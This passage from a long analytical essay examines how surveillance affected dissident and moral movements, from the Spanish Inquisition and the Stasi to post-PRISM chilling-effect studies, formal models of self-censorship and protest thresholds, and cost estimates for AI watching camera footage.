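The list is too simple. Collins points out in *The Catholic South* that Waldensians were still living in the valleys of Piedmont and Calabria in the sixteenth century. Lollards were still meeting in English homes when Luther's books arrived, and the Hussites won legal recognition in Bohemia in 1436.

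Mill's general rule is also close to circular. He thought persecution succeeds "save where the heretics were too strong a party to be effectually persecuted". If we judge the heretics' strength only by whether the persecution failed, no case could disprove the rule. It can be tested if we instead measure strength by counting members beforehand. The rule then fits Solidarity but not the *Chronicle of Current Events*, which lasted fifteen years although the movement behind it was tiny.

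Mill thought the advantage of a true opinion was that, even if it is suppressed, people keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can escape persecution for long enough to grow. On this view, lulls in enforcement matter at least as much as gaps in surveillance.

### How a few inquisitors destroyed Spanish Protestantism

Spain fits the argument about surveillance better than Mill's other examples. In the mid-1540s two clergymen at Seville's cathedral, known as Doctor Egidio and Doctor Constantino, began to win followers by preaching. Small groups met in private houses and at the monastery of San Isidoro del Campo, outside the city. They read Protestant books that Julián Hernández smuggled in. The Inquisition, the church court that prosecuted heresy, made Egidio recant in 1552 but did not break up the circle.

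According to Junta de Andalucía's *Hoja informativa documento del mes diciembre 2019* (2019), Hernández seems to have exposed it in 1557 by mistakenly giving a banned book to an outsider, who was horrified and reported the book. Between 1559 and 1562 the Inquisition tried 166 people at four autos-da-fé, the public ceremonies at which it announced its sentences. After the one in December 1560, executioners burned fifteen men and women, along with the bones of Egidio and Constantino.

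A second circle, in Valladolid, collapsed in 1558. Executed Today's *1559* quotes the historian Joseph Pérez as saying that the prisons soon had no room for newcomers, that inquisitors had to come from Cuenca and Murcia to help with the trials, and that the prisoners needed guards to stop an enraged public from lynching them.

Valladolid was short of inquisitors because Spain had so few. Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021), in *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, count sixteen tribunals in what is now Spain, each headed by three inquisitors, or 48 in all. From more than 67,000 surviving records, they estimate that these tribunals held about 136,000 trials over three and a half centuries. That is some 380 a year, or about 16 per municipality over the whole period. Inquisitors had unpaid local helpers but relied mainly on secret denunciations and testimony from the accused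 person's relatives and acquaintances. They announced sentences in public because a few visible examples could frighten far more people than the tribunals could try.

Once inquisitors had one suspect, they could use that person to find others. *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation*, a study of a single inquisitorial trial, finds that repeated summonses and second interrogations pushed witnesses to name people closer and closer to them, though they resisted naming their own relatives the longest. A single lead could therefore largely substitute for a large surveillance force. In Seville, inquisitors took more than a decade to get the lead that exposed the circle, and until then its members depended on going unnoticed.

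Escaping detection for longer might only have delayed the circles' end. Collins argues that reform in Spain and Italy never won popular affection or even the government's neutrality, so it would have been suppressed sooner or later. Ruiz de Pablos (2018), in *Carlos V y su persecución del Protestantismo*, adds that Castile's nobles lost much of their independence after the crown defeated the Comuneros revolt in 1521. They could not shelter dissenters as German princes sheltered Lutherans. *The disenrollments of the reform* points instead to Catholic values that took shape during the medieval wars against Muslim rulers. Detection explains when the circles fell, but no organised movement replaced them, probably because reformers lacked protectors and sympathisers.

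The destruction was not quite complete. Ruiz de Pablos notes that in 1565 the Inquisition still believed it had not eradicated Lutheranism, and could not arrest some suspects because it lacked proof. It kept finding small groups into the 1570s, especially near the French border. As many as a dozen monks had fled San Isidoro in the spring of 1557, shortly before the discovery, because they had heard rumours that there were heretics in the city. The Inquisition could only burn effigies of them. One of the monks, Casiodoro de Reina, published the first complete Spanish translation of the Bible in Basel in 1569.

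Inquisition officials were supposed to search ships arriving in Spain for such books, but Lea, in *A History of the Inquisition of Spain*, found that merchants in Cádiz and Málaga bribed them, while officials in Barcelona hardly ever went aboard. Yet in 1648 the official at Bilbao reported that no books had arrived for eight years, whereas a single shipment in 1561 had contained forty bales. Lea took this as a measure of how well the Inquisition had isolated Spain. A bribed official would have reported the same thing, so his report is somewhat suspect, though officials at other northern ports also reported few or no books.

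The Inquisition's effects may have lasted for centuries. Drelichman and colleagues measured the share of years in which it tried at least one person from each municipality. Where that share was high, people today are poorer, less educated and less trusting, and they go to church more often. Inquisitors might have preferred poor and pious places, so the researchers used early hospitals as a sign of sixteenth-century wealth. Persecution was five times as intense in towns that had one. Allowing for hospitals reduced the link with present-day income by a third. Drelichman and colleagues say they have not strictly proved causation. If the link is causal, an institution that observed very little of what Spaniards said and did still changed how they lived long after its abolition in 1834.

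### What the Stasi knew in 1989

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had far better coverage. In 1989 it employed about 91,000 people full time and, by the usual estimate, ran about 189,000 informants in a country of 16.4 million. That is roughly one employee or informant for every 60 residents, though some historians think there were far fewer informants.

The East German opposition had few secrets from the Stasi. In June 1989 a Stasi report counted about 160 opposition groups, most of them connected with Protestant churches. It put their active membership at about 2,500 and identified about 60 people as the hard core. Some informants held leading positions, including Wolfgang Schnur, a lawyer who helped found the new party Democratic Awakening, and Ibrahim Böhme, who led the new Social Democrats. Another informant, Knud Wollenberger, reported on his wife, Vera, a peace activist.

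The Stasi's methods worked against groups of this size. The Stasi spread rumours, set members against one another, ruined careers and pushed people to leave for the West. After forty years of Communist rule, there were only 2,500 activists.

But the regime had always depended on more than the Stasi. Soviet tanks had put down an uprising in June 1953, and by 1989 Gorbachev was unwilling to send them again. At the end of August the head of the Stasi, Erich Mielke, asked his regional commanders whether another uprising was about to break out. One assured him that it was not, because the Stasi was there to prevent it. In September Hungary opened its border with Austria, and tens of thousands of East Germans left through it. On 9 October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, where the authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and militiamen. Three local party officials joined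 the conductor Kurt Masur in appealing for calm. The commanders received no clear order from Berlin to attack, and they let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

The Stasi had reports on 2,500 activists, but it still could not tell how many other people would join a march once it looked safe, because most of them had kept their opinions to themselves. By October, however, knowing this would not have helped much, because a list of all 70,000 marchers would have been useful only if the government was prepared to arrest or shoot them.

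### Did surveillance provoke resistance?

People who know they are being watched may also become angry. Hager and Krakowski (2024), in *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, corrected their earlier study, which had seemed to show that surveillance backfired in Upper Silesia, an industrial region of Communist Poland. They had used declassified records to count the secret police officers in each of the region's 297 municipalities, and compared these numbers with 276 protests by Solidarity and its allies between 1980 and 1986. Places with more officers had more protests but less sabotage, which the study measured by how little people produced on supposedly voluntary Saturday workdays.

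The correlation between the number of secret police officers and protest proves little, because police go where they expect trouble. Hager and Krakowski tried to address this problem by studying "spy priests", Catholic priests whom the secret police persuaded or blackmailed into informing from the late 1940s, and who then helped to recruit other informants. The Church had assigned most of them to their parishes before the programme began, usually because an older priest had retired. Hager and Krakowski argue that chance therefore largely determined whether a town had a priest the police could recruit. They used the presence of spy priests to predict how many officers each place would have, then tested whether places with higher predicted numbers had more protest.

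This method identifies a causal effect only if spy priests were not concentrated in places that were already rebellious, and if they affected later protests only by increasing surveillance. The first condition has some support, since neither an 1871 census nor records of unrest before 1949 predicted which places had spy priests. The second is harder to check. Parishioners who found out that their priest had informed on them could have resented the regime for that reason alone.

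The original results showed that surveillance raised protest and lowered sabotage, but the study had left its control variables out of one of the two stages of the calculation. When Hager and Krakowski included them, the estimated effect of each additional officer on protest fell from 0.154 standard deviations to 0.038, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the reduction in sabotage became larger. They stress that the corrected test has few observations and that they have other evidence. Even so, the claim that surveillance caused protest now rests mainly on correlations and on what former dissidents remembered.

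Many dissidents remembered being angry at being watched, and others wanted to prove that they were not informers themselves. When Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice in 1977, members suspected him of working for the police and asked him to take part in a public hunger strike, which he did. Both reactions require people to notice the surveillance, and the study predicts that less visible digital monitoring will provoke less resistance.

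Their explanation for the fall in sabotage is less convincing. They play down fear of the police and credit protest leaders, especially in Solidarity, who kept their followers disciplined so that the police had no excuse to attack. But the sabotage figures stop in 1979, the year before Solidarity was founded. Fear of the police seems at least as likely an explanation.

The damage to trust is better established. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared parts of East Germany where the Stasi had used more spies with parts where it had used fewer, including neighbouring areas on either side of its administrative borders. In places with more spies, people trusted one another and public institutions less, even after reunification. They also earned less, faced more unemployment and were less likely to work for themselves. Neither this study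 nor the Spanish one counted moral movements. But a movement like Mattachine, whose early members were mostly strangers, needs its members to trust one another, so surveillance could hinder new movements for years after it ends.

### The cases compared

The table separates what the authorities knew from what they could do and what they chose to do.

| Case | Did the authorities know? | Could they act? | Did they choose to? | What happened |
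|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Liberator*, Boston | Yes | Southern states could not; Boston had no law against it | Southerners could only complain | Published until 1865 |
| Abolitionists in the slave states | Usually | Yes | Yes | Open movement almost disappeared |
| Christians under Trajan's policy | Only if someone accused them | Yes | Punished the accused but did not search | Kept growing |
| Protestants in Seville and Valladolid | Not the full circles until 1557–58 | Yes | Yes, severely | Destroyed by 1562 |
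| Secret Baptist presses | Knew of them but not where they were | Yes, once found | Yes | Lost several sites |
| Ukrainian Greek Catholic priests | Usually | Yes | Selectively after Stalin | Survived until legal in 1989 |
| *Chronicle of Current Events* | Named the founders within weeks | Yes | Selectively at first, fully by the early 1980s | Ended in 1983 |
| Mattachine, 1950–52 | Apparently not | Yes | Never had to decide | Grew from 5 to perhaps 2,000 |
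| American gay-rights groups after 1953 | Yes | Partly | Harassed them | Survived |
| German gay-rights movement | Yes | Yes | Only from 1933 | Open for 36 years, then destroyed |
| Solidarity under martial law | Knew many activists | Partly | Interned thousands | Survived underground |
| East German opposition | Yes | Yes, until the crowds grew | Yes, then hesitated | Small until 1989, then successful |

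The clearest contrast is between Spain and East Germany. The Spanish Inquisition, with forty-eight inquisitors and their helpers, destroyed a movement it had failed to notice for years, while the Stasi could not stop one whose leaders included its own informants. The Inquisition had the support of a confident government and an angry public, whereas the Stasi had lost its Soviet backing and faced crowds too large to imprison.

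### Which movements depended on not being seen?

One way to sort the cases is to ask what would have happened if the authorities had known everything but had the same powers and intentions. Concealment added little where a court or a border protected a publication, as with *ONE*, *Der Kreis* and *The Liberator*.

Some authorities, such as Pliny and the Berlin police before 1933, knew about a movement but did not think it worth destroying. Better information would not necessarily have made them harsher, though it might have if it had shown how far the movement would spread.

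Hesitation by the people who had to carry out orders was decisive in Leipzig but in few of the other cases. Officials who ignored the rules could also hurt dissenters, as southern postmasters did when they held back abolitionist mail.

The trouble that punishment would cause the authorities explains more, including why Stalin's successors left so many known Baptists and dissidents free. Surveillance still matters here, because the amount of trouble depends on when the authorities discover a movement. Arresting Mattachine's five founders in 1950 would have caused almost no trouble, whereas Poland could not intern every member of Solidarity. A movement that is too big to punish may have grown that large only because nobody noticed it when it was small.

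Some movements began in public. In September 1976 fourteen Polish intellectuals founded the Workers' Defence Committee, or KOR, to help workers whom the state had jailed or sacked after strikes. They published their names and addresses. The police beat and jailed some of its members, but the government depended on Western loans and never crushed the committee. Many of its members later advised Solidarity. Hirschfeld and his three colleagues also began in public. Both groups could start openly because the authorities were unwilling to use all the power they had.

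Concealment was essential where the authorities were willing and able to punish dissenters. The Protestants of Seville depended on it for as long as they lasted, the Baptist printers for as long as they kept a site running, and Mattachine probably for its first two years. The sailors who smuggled Walker's *Appeal* and the people who hid fugitive slaves also depended on it, although the abolitionist movement as a whole did not. The *Chronicle* and the Greek Catholic priests are mixed cases, since the police knew many of the people involved but not everything they did.

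On this count, fewer than half of the movements depended mainly on secrecy. The true proportion is probably higher, because a group that needed secrecy and lost it in its first few months would rarely have lasted long enough to appear in the table.

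## How does being watched change what people say and do?

Police files record what authorities knew about a movement, but they seldom show what other people chose not to say or read because they thought someone might be watching. In his 2018 essay *How Surveillance Inhibits Freedom of Expression*, Schneier calls it obvious that people under government surveillance speak less freely and become conformists. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2013. Most of the effects they have found are modest, and they come from settings where hardly anyone expected to be punished.

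### Reading and searching after the PRISM leak

The exposure of PRISM in June 2013 gave researchers a natural experiment. According to leaked slides, the US National Security Agency had been collecting data from Microsoft since 2007 and from Google since 2009. The surveillance did not suddenly increase that June, but far more people knew about it.

In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. He chose articles that matched terrorism keywords the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles drew 81 million views in total. He fitted one trend line to the months before the June 2013 leak and another to the months after it, then measured the gap between the lines in that month.

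The drop was about 995,000 views, or more than 30 per cent of the total for May. Wars in Gaza had caused spikes in traffic to the article on Hamas, and excluding that article, the drop was just under 25 per cent. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by about 41,000 a month, but after June they fell by about 26,000 a month.

Part of this drop was not specific to the terrorism articles, since views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in the same month. That leaves roughly 10 percentage points that could be due to the leak. Penney also looked at articles that should not have worried readers. Views of articles on infrastructure fell by only 2 per cent, but views of articles on domestic security agencies fell by 19 per cent. He calls the second drop statistically insignificant, although his table gives a p-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant.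 Once he corrects for the fact that each month's traffic tends to resemble the last, the drop for the security articles shrinks to 7 per cent and is no longer significant. The drop for the 30 terrorism articles in the same comparison stays at 25 per cent. The result therefore holds, but it depends on that correction more than he suggests.

The long-term decline is less convincing than the sudden drop. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. Penney's figures for the whole of Wikipedia covered all platforms, so they kept growing as the desktop counts lost readers. The gradual move to phones could explain part of the later decline, but not a sudden fall in one month. His regression also does not adjust for the seasons, and many students stop writing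 essays in June.

Readers with a strong enough reason seem to have ignored the risk. In July 2014, a year after the leak, the Hamas article had 1.2 million views, compared with about 72,000 in a normal month. Penney suggests that the war may have attracted new readers who knew or cared less about surveillance, but he can't tell from his data who they were.

Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners during 2013. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to cause trouble with the government, a friend or an employer. After the Snowden leak, searches for terms rated more likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10 per cent. Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they repeated the analysis with a false leak date in June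 2012, so the time of year probably doesn't explain the fall.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Google publishes a relative index rather than the number of searches, and Penney gives the fall in the same study as 5 per cent, not 10. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, described an early version of the study that found a small decrease in the United States and none elsewhere, while the 2015 version reports declines abroad too. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, searches returned to their normal pace after a few months.

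Other evidence points to little or no effect. Penney describes a large body of research on the "privacy paradox", which finds that people who say they worry about online privacy often do little to protect it. He also cites an experiment by Hermstrüwer and Dickert in which the risk of online exposure did not make people's behaviour any less varied or idiosyncratic. However, 28 per cent of the American writers who answered a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN said they had censored themselves because of the leak, though worried writers may have been more likely to reply.

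*The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, a review by Marthews and Tucker, gives one reason to expect people to react weakly to mass data collection. Drivers who see a police car by the road know that an officer may be interested in them, whereas a programme that collects everyone's data does not single anyone out. A secret policeman who invites someone for a conversation, as the KGB did, sends a much stronger signal than PRISM.

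People also react more when punishment is likely. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) cites a study of Twitter users in Hong Kong after China imposed a national security law there. Users deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from sensitive topics. The law changed the penalties for speech as well as the risk of detection, so the study is evidence about the effects of enforcement at least as much as surveillance.

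### Fear or conformity?

Fear of prosecution probably explains little of what Penney found, since nobody had gone to prison for reading Wikipedia. In his later work, including a book also called *Chilling Effects*, he argues that people who feel watched and are unsure what is safe tend to follow what they take to be the social norm, which would make chilling effects mainly a form of conformity.

If people simply weigh the risk of punishment, a government's credible promise not to punish anyone should end the chilling effect. If they are conforming, the effect could outlast the promise, and it would push them to say conventional things as well as to avoid unconventional ones. Wikipedia's traffic can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because it only shows what people stopped reading.

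An experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, comes closer. Her paper, *Under Surveillance* (2016), builds on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who believe they are in a minority keep quiet because they fear isolation. She showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, and reminded some of them that the government might be monitoring their online activity. She also asked participants whether they considered surveillance justified and what they thought most Americans believed about the airstrikes.

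Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds* reports that people who supported surveillance spoke out more when they thought the majority agreed with them and less when they thought it did not. People who merely tolerated surveillance showed a similar but weaker pattern, and people who objected to it did not follow the pattern. The first two groups made up most of the sample.

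The founders of a dissenting moral movement are more likely to come from the last group, so Stoycheff's results suggest that the first people surveillance silences may instead be those who trust the government but privately doubt one of its policies. A new movement needs such people as listeners and recruits, and may never learn they exist.

The experiment can't support much more than that. Quartz's *research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse* explains that participants only said how likely they were to like, share or comment on the post, and nobody observed whether they would. Stoycheff also didn't establish why they held back. In a passage of the paper quoted by Boing Boing (2016), she notes that the usual measure of fear of isolation concerns other members of society and leaves out what a government can do, such as costing someone a job.

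### The factory behind a curtain

All of these studies concern reading or speaking. Marlinspike's argument was also about what people do, and the best experiment on how being watched changes that took place in a mobile phone factory in southern China.

In *The Transparency Paradox* (2012), Ethan Bernstein, who studies organisations at Harvard, described a factory with open floors so that managers could see every production line. He placed Chinese-speaking students on the lines as ordinary workers, and they found that their colleagues knew faster ways to do the job but hid them. When a manager came near, the workers went back to the official method, because explaining an unapproved one took time and could get them into trouble.

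Bernstein then hung curtains around a few randomly chosen lines. Output on those lines rose by 10 to 15 per cent compared with the others and stayed higher for the months the experiment lasted. Behind the curtains, workers swapped tasks, taught one another tricks and solved problems together before anyone outside noticed.

This is good evidence that people try more new things when their superiors can't see them. It supports the claim, which neither Penney nor Stoycheff tested, that people need private space to practise something unapproved. But only a few lines had curtains, and some of the improvement may have come from fewer interruptions.

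The workers also had an easier task than moral dissenters. They and their managers both wanted to make more phones, so the workers could safely reveal a new method once they knew it worked. A gay couple in 1950 could not win over the vice squad by showing that their relationship worked. The curtain hid the workers from their managers but not from one another, and the factory still counted their output. A monitor that can see behind every curtain would remove this kind of privacy. Even if it never punished anyone, workers who expect to explain each experiment will try fewer of them.

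### A model of defiance and self-censorship

None of these studies varied surveillance and punishment separately. Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest do so in a mathematical model of one authority and many individuals. It uses five quantities:

- Desired dissent, δ, is how far a person would like to go in opposing the authority, from 0 to 1.
- Boldness, β, is how much the person cares about acting on that wish compared with avoiding punishment.
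- Tolerance, τ, is the amount of dissent the authority permits.
- Severity, ψ, is how much a punishment hurts.
- Surveillance, ν, runs from 0 to 1 and raises the chance that the authority sees a given act.

In the model, the authority sees an act of dissent of size *a* with probability ν + (1 − ν)*a*. It is therefore more likely to notice larger acts, and at ν = 1 it sees every act. Under uniform punishment, the authority imposes the same penalty, ψ, for every act it sees that exceeds its tolerance.

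A person who wants to dissent more than the authority allows has two sensible choices under this rule. Stopping at τ is safe. Going all the way to δ brings a benefit of β(δ − τ) and an expected punishment of ψ(ν + (1 − ν)δ). Anything in between carries the full penalty for less satisfaction. Setting the benefit equal to the expected punishment gives the level of desired dissent above which a person defies the authority:

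δ > (βτ + νψ) / (β − (1 − ν)ψ)

This holds as long as the bottom of the fraction is positive. If it is not, the person always stops at τ.

Suppose the authority tolerates nothing, so τ = 0, and everyone has a boldness of 1.5. With severity at 1 and surveillance at 0.2, the threshold is 0.2 / 0.7, or about 0.29. Anyone who wants to dissent more than that speaks, and everyone else keeps quiet. Perfect surveillance raises the threshold to 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The table gives the threshold for other combinations.

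| Surveillance (ν) | Severity 0.5 | Severity 1 | Severity 1.4 | Severity 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone speaks | Everyone speaks | Everyone speaks | Nobody speaks |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.74 | Nobody speaks |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.88 | Nobody speaks |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.93 | Nobody speaks |

At a severity of 1, perfect surveillance silences people with mild or moderate objections, but those with the strongest objections still speak. They know the authority will catch them and they accept the penalty, as the Soviet Baptists did when they told the city about their prayer meeting. The authority has to raise severity above their boldness of 1.5 to silence them too.

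Once it does that, everyone falls silent at every level of surveillance, even zero. This result comes from the assumption that louder dissent is easier to see, so that someone who dissents as much as possible is certain to be caught even if the authority has no cameras. The assumption fits a street protest or a signed petition, but not the Baptist printers in David Koop's attic, whose offence was serious but very hard to see. The model leaves out dissent that is both strong and well hidden, the kind on which the argument about surveillance depends. It therefore probably understates the harm that better surveillance would have done to the secret presses.

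The form of punishment also changes who keeps quiet. If the penalty grows with the offence, the people with the strongest objections hold back. With the same boldness, a severity of 1 and surveillance of 0.2, everyone whose desired dissent is below about 0.81 acts on it fully, while people with stronger views stop at 0.81. Daymude and colleagues compare this to "lying flat", a 2021 Chinese meme in which young people expressed weariness with overwork, mostly online, where little was at stake. An authority that punishes in proportion to the offence may see plenty of grumbling but little open opposition.

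People in the model respond to how much they think they are being watched, even when they are wrong. A surveillance programme that nobody suspects has no chilling effect, although it can still lead to arrests. This fits the Mattachine members who kept attending meetings because they did not know the FBI had their names. The model also implies that a government can chill speech by exaggerating what it can see.

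### Why an authority might tolerate a bold population

In the model, an authority can always end open dissent with a policy of tolerating none, seeing everything and threatening a penalty so severe that nobody risks it. It then never has to punish anyone. The question is whether an authority that starts with moderate policies would end up adopting this one.

Daymude and colleagues simulated this with 100,000 people. In each round, which stands for a few days or weeks, the authority makes a small random change to its tolerance, severity or surveillance. It keeps the change unless the amount of dissent people express plus the amount of punishment it hands out goes up. A penalty therefore counts against the authority as much as it hurts the person punished.

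In one run with a fairly timid population, the authority first became more tolerant, because punishing the many people who were speaking out would have been too burdensome. By about round 250 it permitted everything. It then gradually lowered its tolerance while raising severity and surveillance. People with strong views expressed slightly less dissent to stay within the rules, then less again. The boldest held out for a while, causing a spike in punishments, but by round 5,000 almost nobody dissented. Daymude and colleagues compare this to Mao's Hundred Flowers Campaign of 1956–57, when the Chinese government invited criticism and then sent thousands of the critics to labour camps.

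When people were much bolder on average and had moderate levels of desired dissent, the authority almost never ended up suppressing dissent and instead settled on tolerating nearly all of it. A simplified case shows why. Everyone is identical, with a desired dissent of 0.5 and a boldness of 3, while surveillance is 0.5 and tolerance is zero. Each person keeps speaking until severity reaches 2. The table shows the authority's burden per person as severity rises to that level.

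| Severity | Does the person speak? | Cost if punishing is expensive | Cost if punishing is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | Yes | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.50 |
| 2.1 | No | 0 | 0 |

Full tolerance costs the authority 0.50 per person. An authority that starts at a severity of 0.2 and moves in small steps finds that every increase raises its costs, so it retreats towards tolerance. It never learns that its costs would vanish at a severity just above 2. If boldness were 1 instead of 3, people would fall silent at a severity of about 0.67, which a moderate authority could reach by accident or already exceed when it starts.

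Boldness stops protecting people if the authority loses nothing by punishing them. In the last column, nothing deters the authority from punishing more severely, so it eventually crosses the threshold. If AI greatly reduced the resources needed for enforcement, boldness would therefore protect people less. The KGB's warnings were already a penalty that required few resources.

The protection also depends on the authority working by trial and error. An authority that already knew how bold its subjects were, or knew the paper's findings, could skip the burdensome middle stage and announce a severity of 2.1 at once. People would still have to believe the threat, and Stalin's successors would have struggled to convince them because they themselves feared reviving mass terror.

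Daymude and colleagues conclude that early defiance is valuable because it can deter an authority from adopting harsher policies. They point to China's Green Dam filtering software, which the government postponed in 2009 after a public backlash, though it later returned in modified forms. In their model, boldness mostly delays harsher policies, but a few extra decades may be enough for a moral movement.

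The main simulations keep each person's desired dissent fixed, so people choose how much of their opinion to express but never change their minds. The model therefore describes part of how a view spreads, but not how it forms. In a preliminary extension, Daymude and colleagues let people's views or boldness drift towards the average of their neighbours'. This usually pulled the few strong dissenters towards the quiet majority, unless they were exceptionally well connected. They conclude that averaging alone can't explain how a small group sets off a mass movement.

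### One person's threshold

The sociologist Mark Granovetter had offered a different explanation in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join a protest or riot before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 people are taking part.

In his best-known example, 100 people have gathered in a square and their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person at 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person at 1 to join in. Those two are enough for the person at 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

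If the person whose threshold is 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would break a window and nobody would follow, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two people to go first. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would report a mob in one case and a lone vandal in the other. Granovetter argued that we therefore can't infer what a crowd wants from what it does.

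A small chilling effect can therefore have very large consequences. If surveillance made each of the original 100 people slightly more cautious, raising every threshold by 1, nobody would start. But in a crowd where ten people were willing to start alone, surveillance that frightened off half of them might make no difference. The outcome depends on how the thresholds are distributed, and nobody has measured that for a real movement before it began. So the modest falls measured by Penney and by Marthews and Tucker don't prove that surveillance does either little or great harm to new movements.

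### Why 1989 surprised everyone

Timur Kuran used thresholds to explain the fall of Communism in eastern Europe in his article *Now Out of Never* (1991) and his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He began with preference falsification, in which people publicly support a government they privately oppose. This protects them from punishment, but lying is psychologically uncomfortable. As open opposition grows, speaking out becomes safer. A person's threshold is the point at which they find speaking out worth the risk.

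The Communist governments looked stable because most people publicly supported them or kept quiet. Each citizen could see everyone else's compliance but not their doubts. Kuran borrowed an example from the Czech dissident Václav Havel, in which a greengrocer puts a sign reading "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window. He doesn't care about the slogan but displays it because he could get into trouble if he didn't. His sign helps persuade the next shopkeeper that everyone conforms.

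Several events in 1989 lowered people's thresholds for protesting, including Gorbachev's decision to keep Soviet troops in their barracks, Poland's partly free elections and the opening of Hungary's border. Each march that ended without a massacre made the next one safer to join. Attendance at Leipzig's weekly demonstrations grew from several thousand in late September to more than 100,000 a week after the peaceful march of 9 October.

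Four months after the Berlin Wall opened, a survey institute asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Only 5 per cent said yes, another 18 per cent said yes, but not so fast, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise. East Germans had made the revolution themselves, but most of them had not known how many others shared their views.

Kuran's theory explains why nobody saw the revolution coming, but for the same reason it is hard to test. We can only guess at people's thresholds before they act, and after a regime falls, people who had been fairly content have good reason to say they always hated it, which is also preference falsification. Kuran does not deny the importance of Gorbachev's decision, and a sceptic could say it alone explains the timing. But it can't explain why East Germans themselves were so surprised by what followed.

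He also thought that preference falsification could eventually change what people privately believe. If nobody dares to criticise a practice in public, people stop hearing reasons to object to it. The first generation knows the arguments but won't repeat them, so the next may never hear them. Surveillance that only controls speech could then also keep dissenting views from forming, though this would take decades rather than months.

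### If the authority could see private views

The Stasi could not tell how many people would march, partly because fear of the Stasi had kept them quiet. The more effectively a state punishes dissent, the less it learns about what its citizens want. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. A monitor that could infer people's private views from their behaviour would remove much of this dilemma.

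Such a monitor would also help an authority choose its targets. Suppose the police can arrest one person in Granovetter's crowd before the riot starts. If they choose at random, about 50 people will still riot on average, because everyone with a lower threshold than the arrested person joins in. If they know the thresholds, they can arrest the person at 0, and nobody riots. A real crowd would usually have several people willing to start and several more ready to follow, so one arrest would seldom be enough. But an authority that knew everyone's threshold could work out the fewest arrests needed to prevent a riot. It could also offer some of those people a job or a flat instead, and nobody else would notice.

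Citizens would gain nothing from the authority's knowledge unless the authority published it, because a greengrocer, for example, would still see only the signs in other shop windows.

The authority would have good reason not to punish people for their views alone. In Daymude and colleagues' model, people censor themselves because silence keeps them safe. If the authority punished everyone it believed disloyal equally, whether or not they had spoken, silence would no longer protect them and they might as well speak. A careful authority would use what it inferred to decide whom to watch or warn, and punish only open dissent. People who knew about the system would still have a reason to avoid books and friends that might make them look disloyal, much as some of the readers Penney studied seem to have avoided articles about terrorism. This avoidance would interfere with formation more directly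 than any penalty for speech.

Even a very good monitor would have trouble measuring people's thresholds for joining a protest, because they change with what others are doing, how the police behaved last week and whether a friend is going. Many of the people who marched in Leipzig in October 1989 could not have said in August what would bring them onto the street. An authority that read their opinions correctly in August might still have been wrong about what they would do two months later.

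## What can AI monitoring do in 2026?

AI systems in 2026 are much better at identifying people than at judging what they think or will do next. Governments can recognise faces in a crowd, and language models can often work out who is behind a pseudonym. But there is no good evidence that any government can measure its citizens' private views, let alone predict when each of them would join a protest.

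### What would it cost to watch every camera?

Most surveillance footage has always gone unwatched because no government could pay enough people to watch it. In March 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, estimated the cost of having an AI model watch it instead. He assumed that the United States has 100 million cameras and that the model examines one frame from each every ten seconds. He also assumed that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units companies use to price a model's use, and that a million tokens cost $0.10.

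A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so each camera supplies 3.15 million frames.

- Frames per year: 100 million × 3.15 million = 315 trillion
- Tokens per year: 315 trillion × 1,000 = 315,000 trillion
- Cost per year: 315,000 trillion ÷ 1 million × $0.10 = $31.5 billion

The political scientist Rory Truex says in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that China has about 400 million cameras, so the same calculation gives $126 billion a year. For comparison, the Hong Kong democracy activist Nathan Law (2026), in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship*, cites a Taiwanese estimate that China spent $198.5 billion on domestic security in 2019.

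Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold every year, but offers no evidence for that rate. If he is right, the American bill will be about $3 million by 2030. It will be about $390 million if prices fall threefold a year and about $2 billion if they only halve each year, and a large government could afford any of these amounts.

The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the video, much of which belongs to shops and homeowners, and of storing the model's descriptions. On the other hand, a simple motion detector could reduce the cost by skipping most frames, which show an empty car park or corridor. More importantly, the estimate covers describing each frame but not identifying the people in it. A description such as "A woman in a red coat enters a church" is useful to the police only when they can attach a name to it.

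### Naming pseudonymous writers

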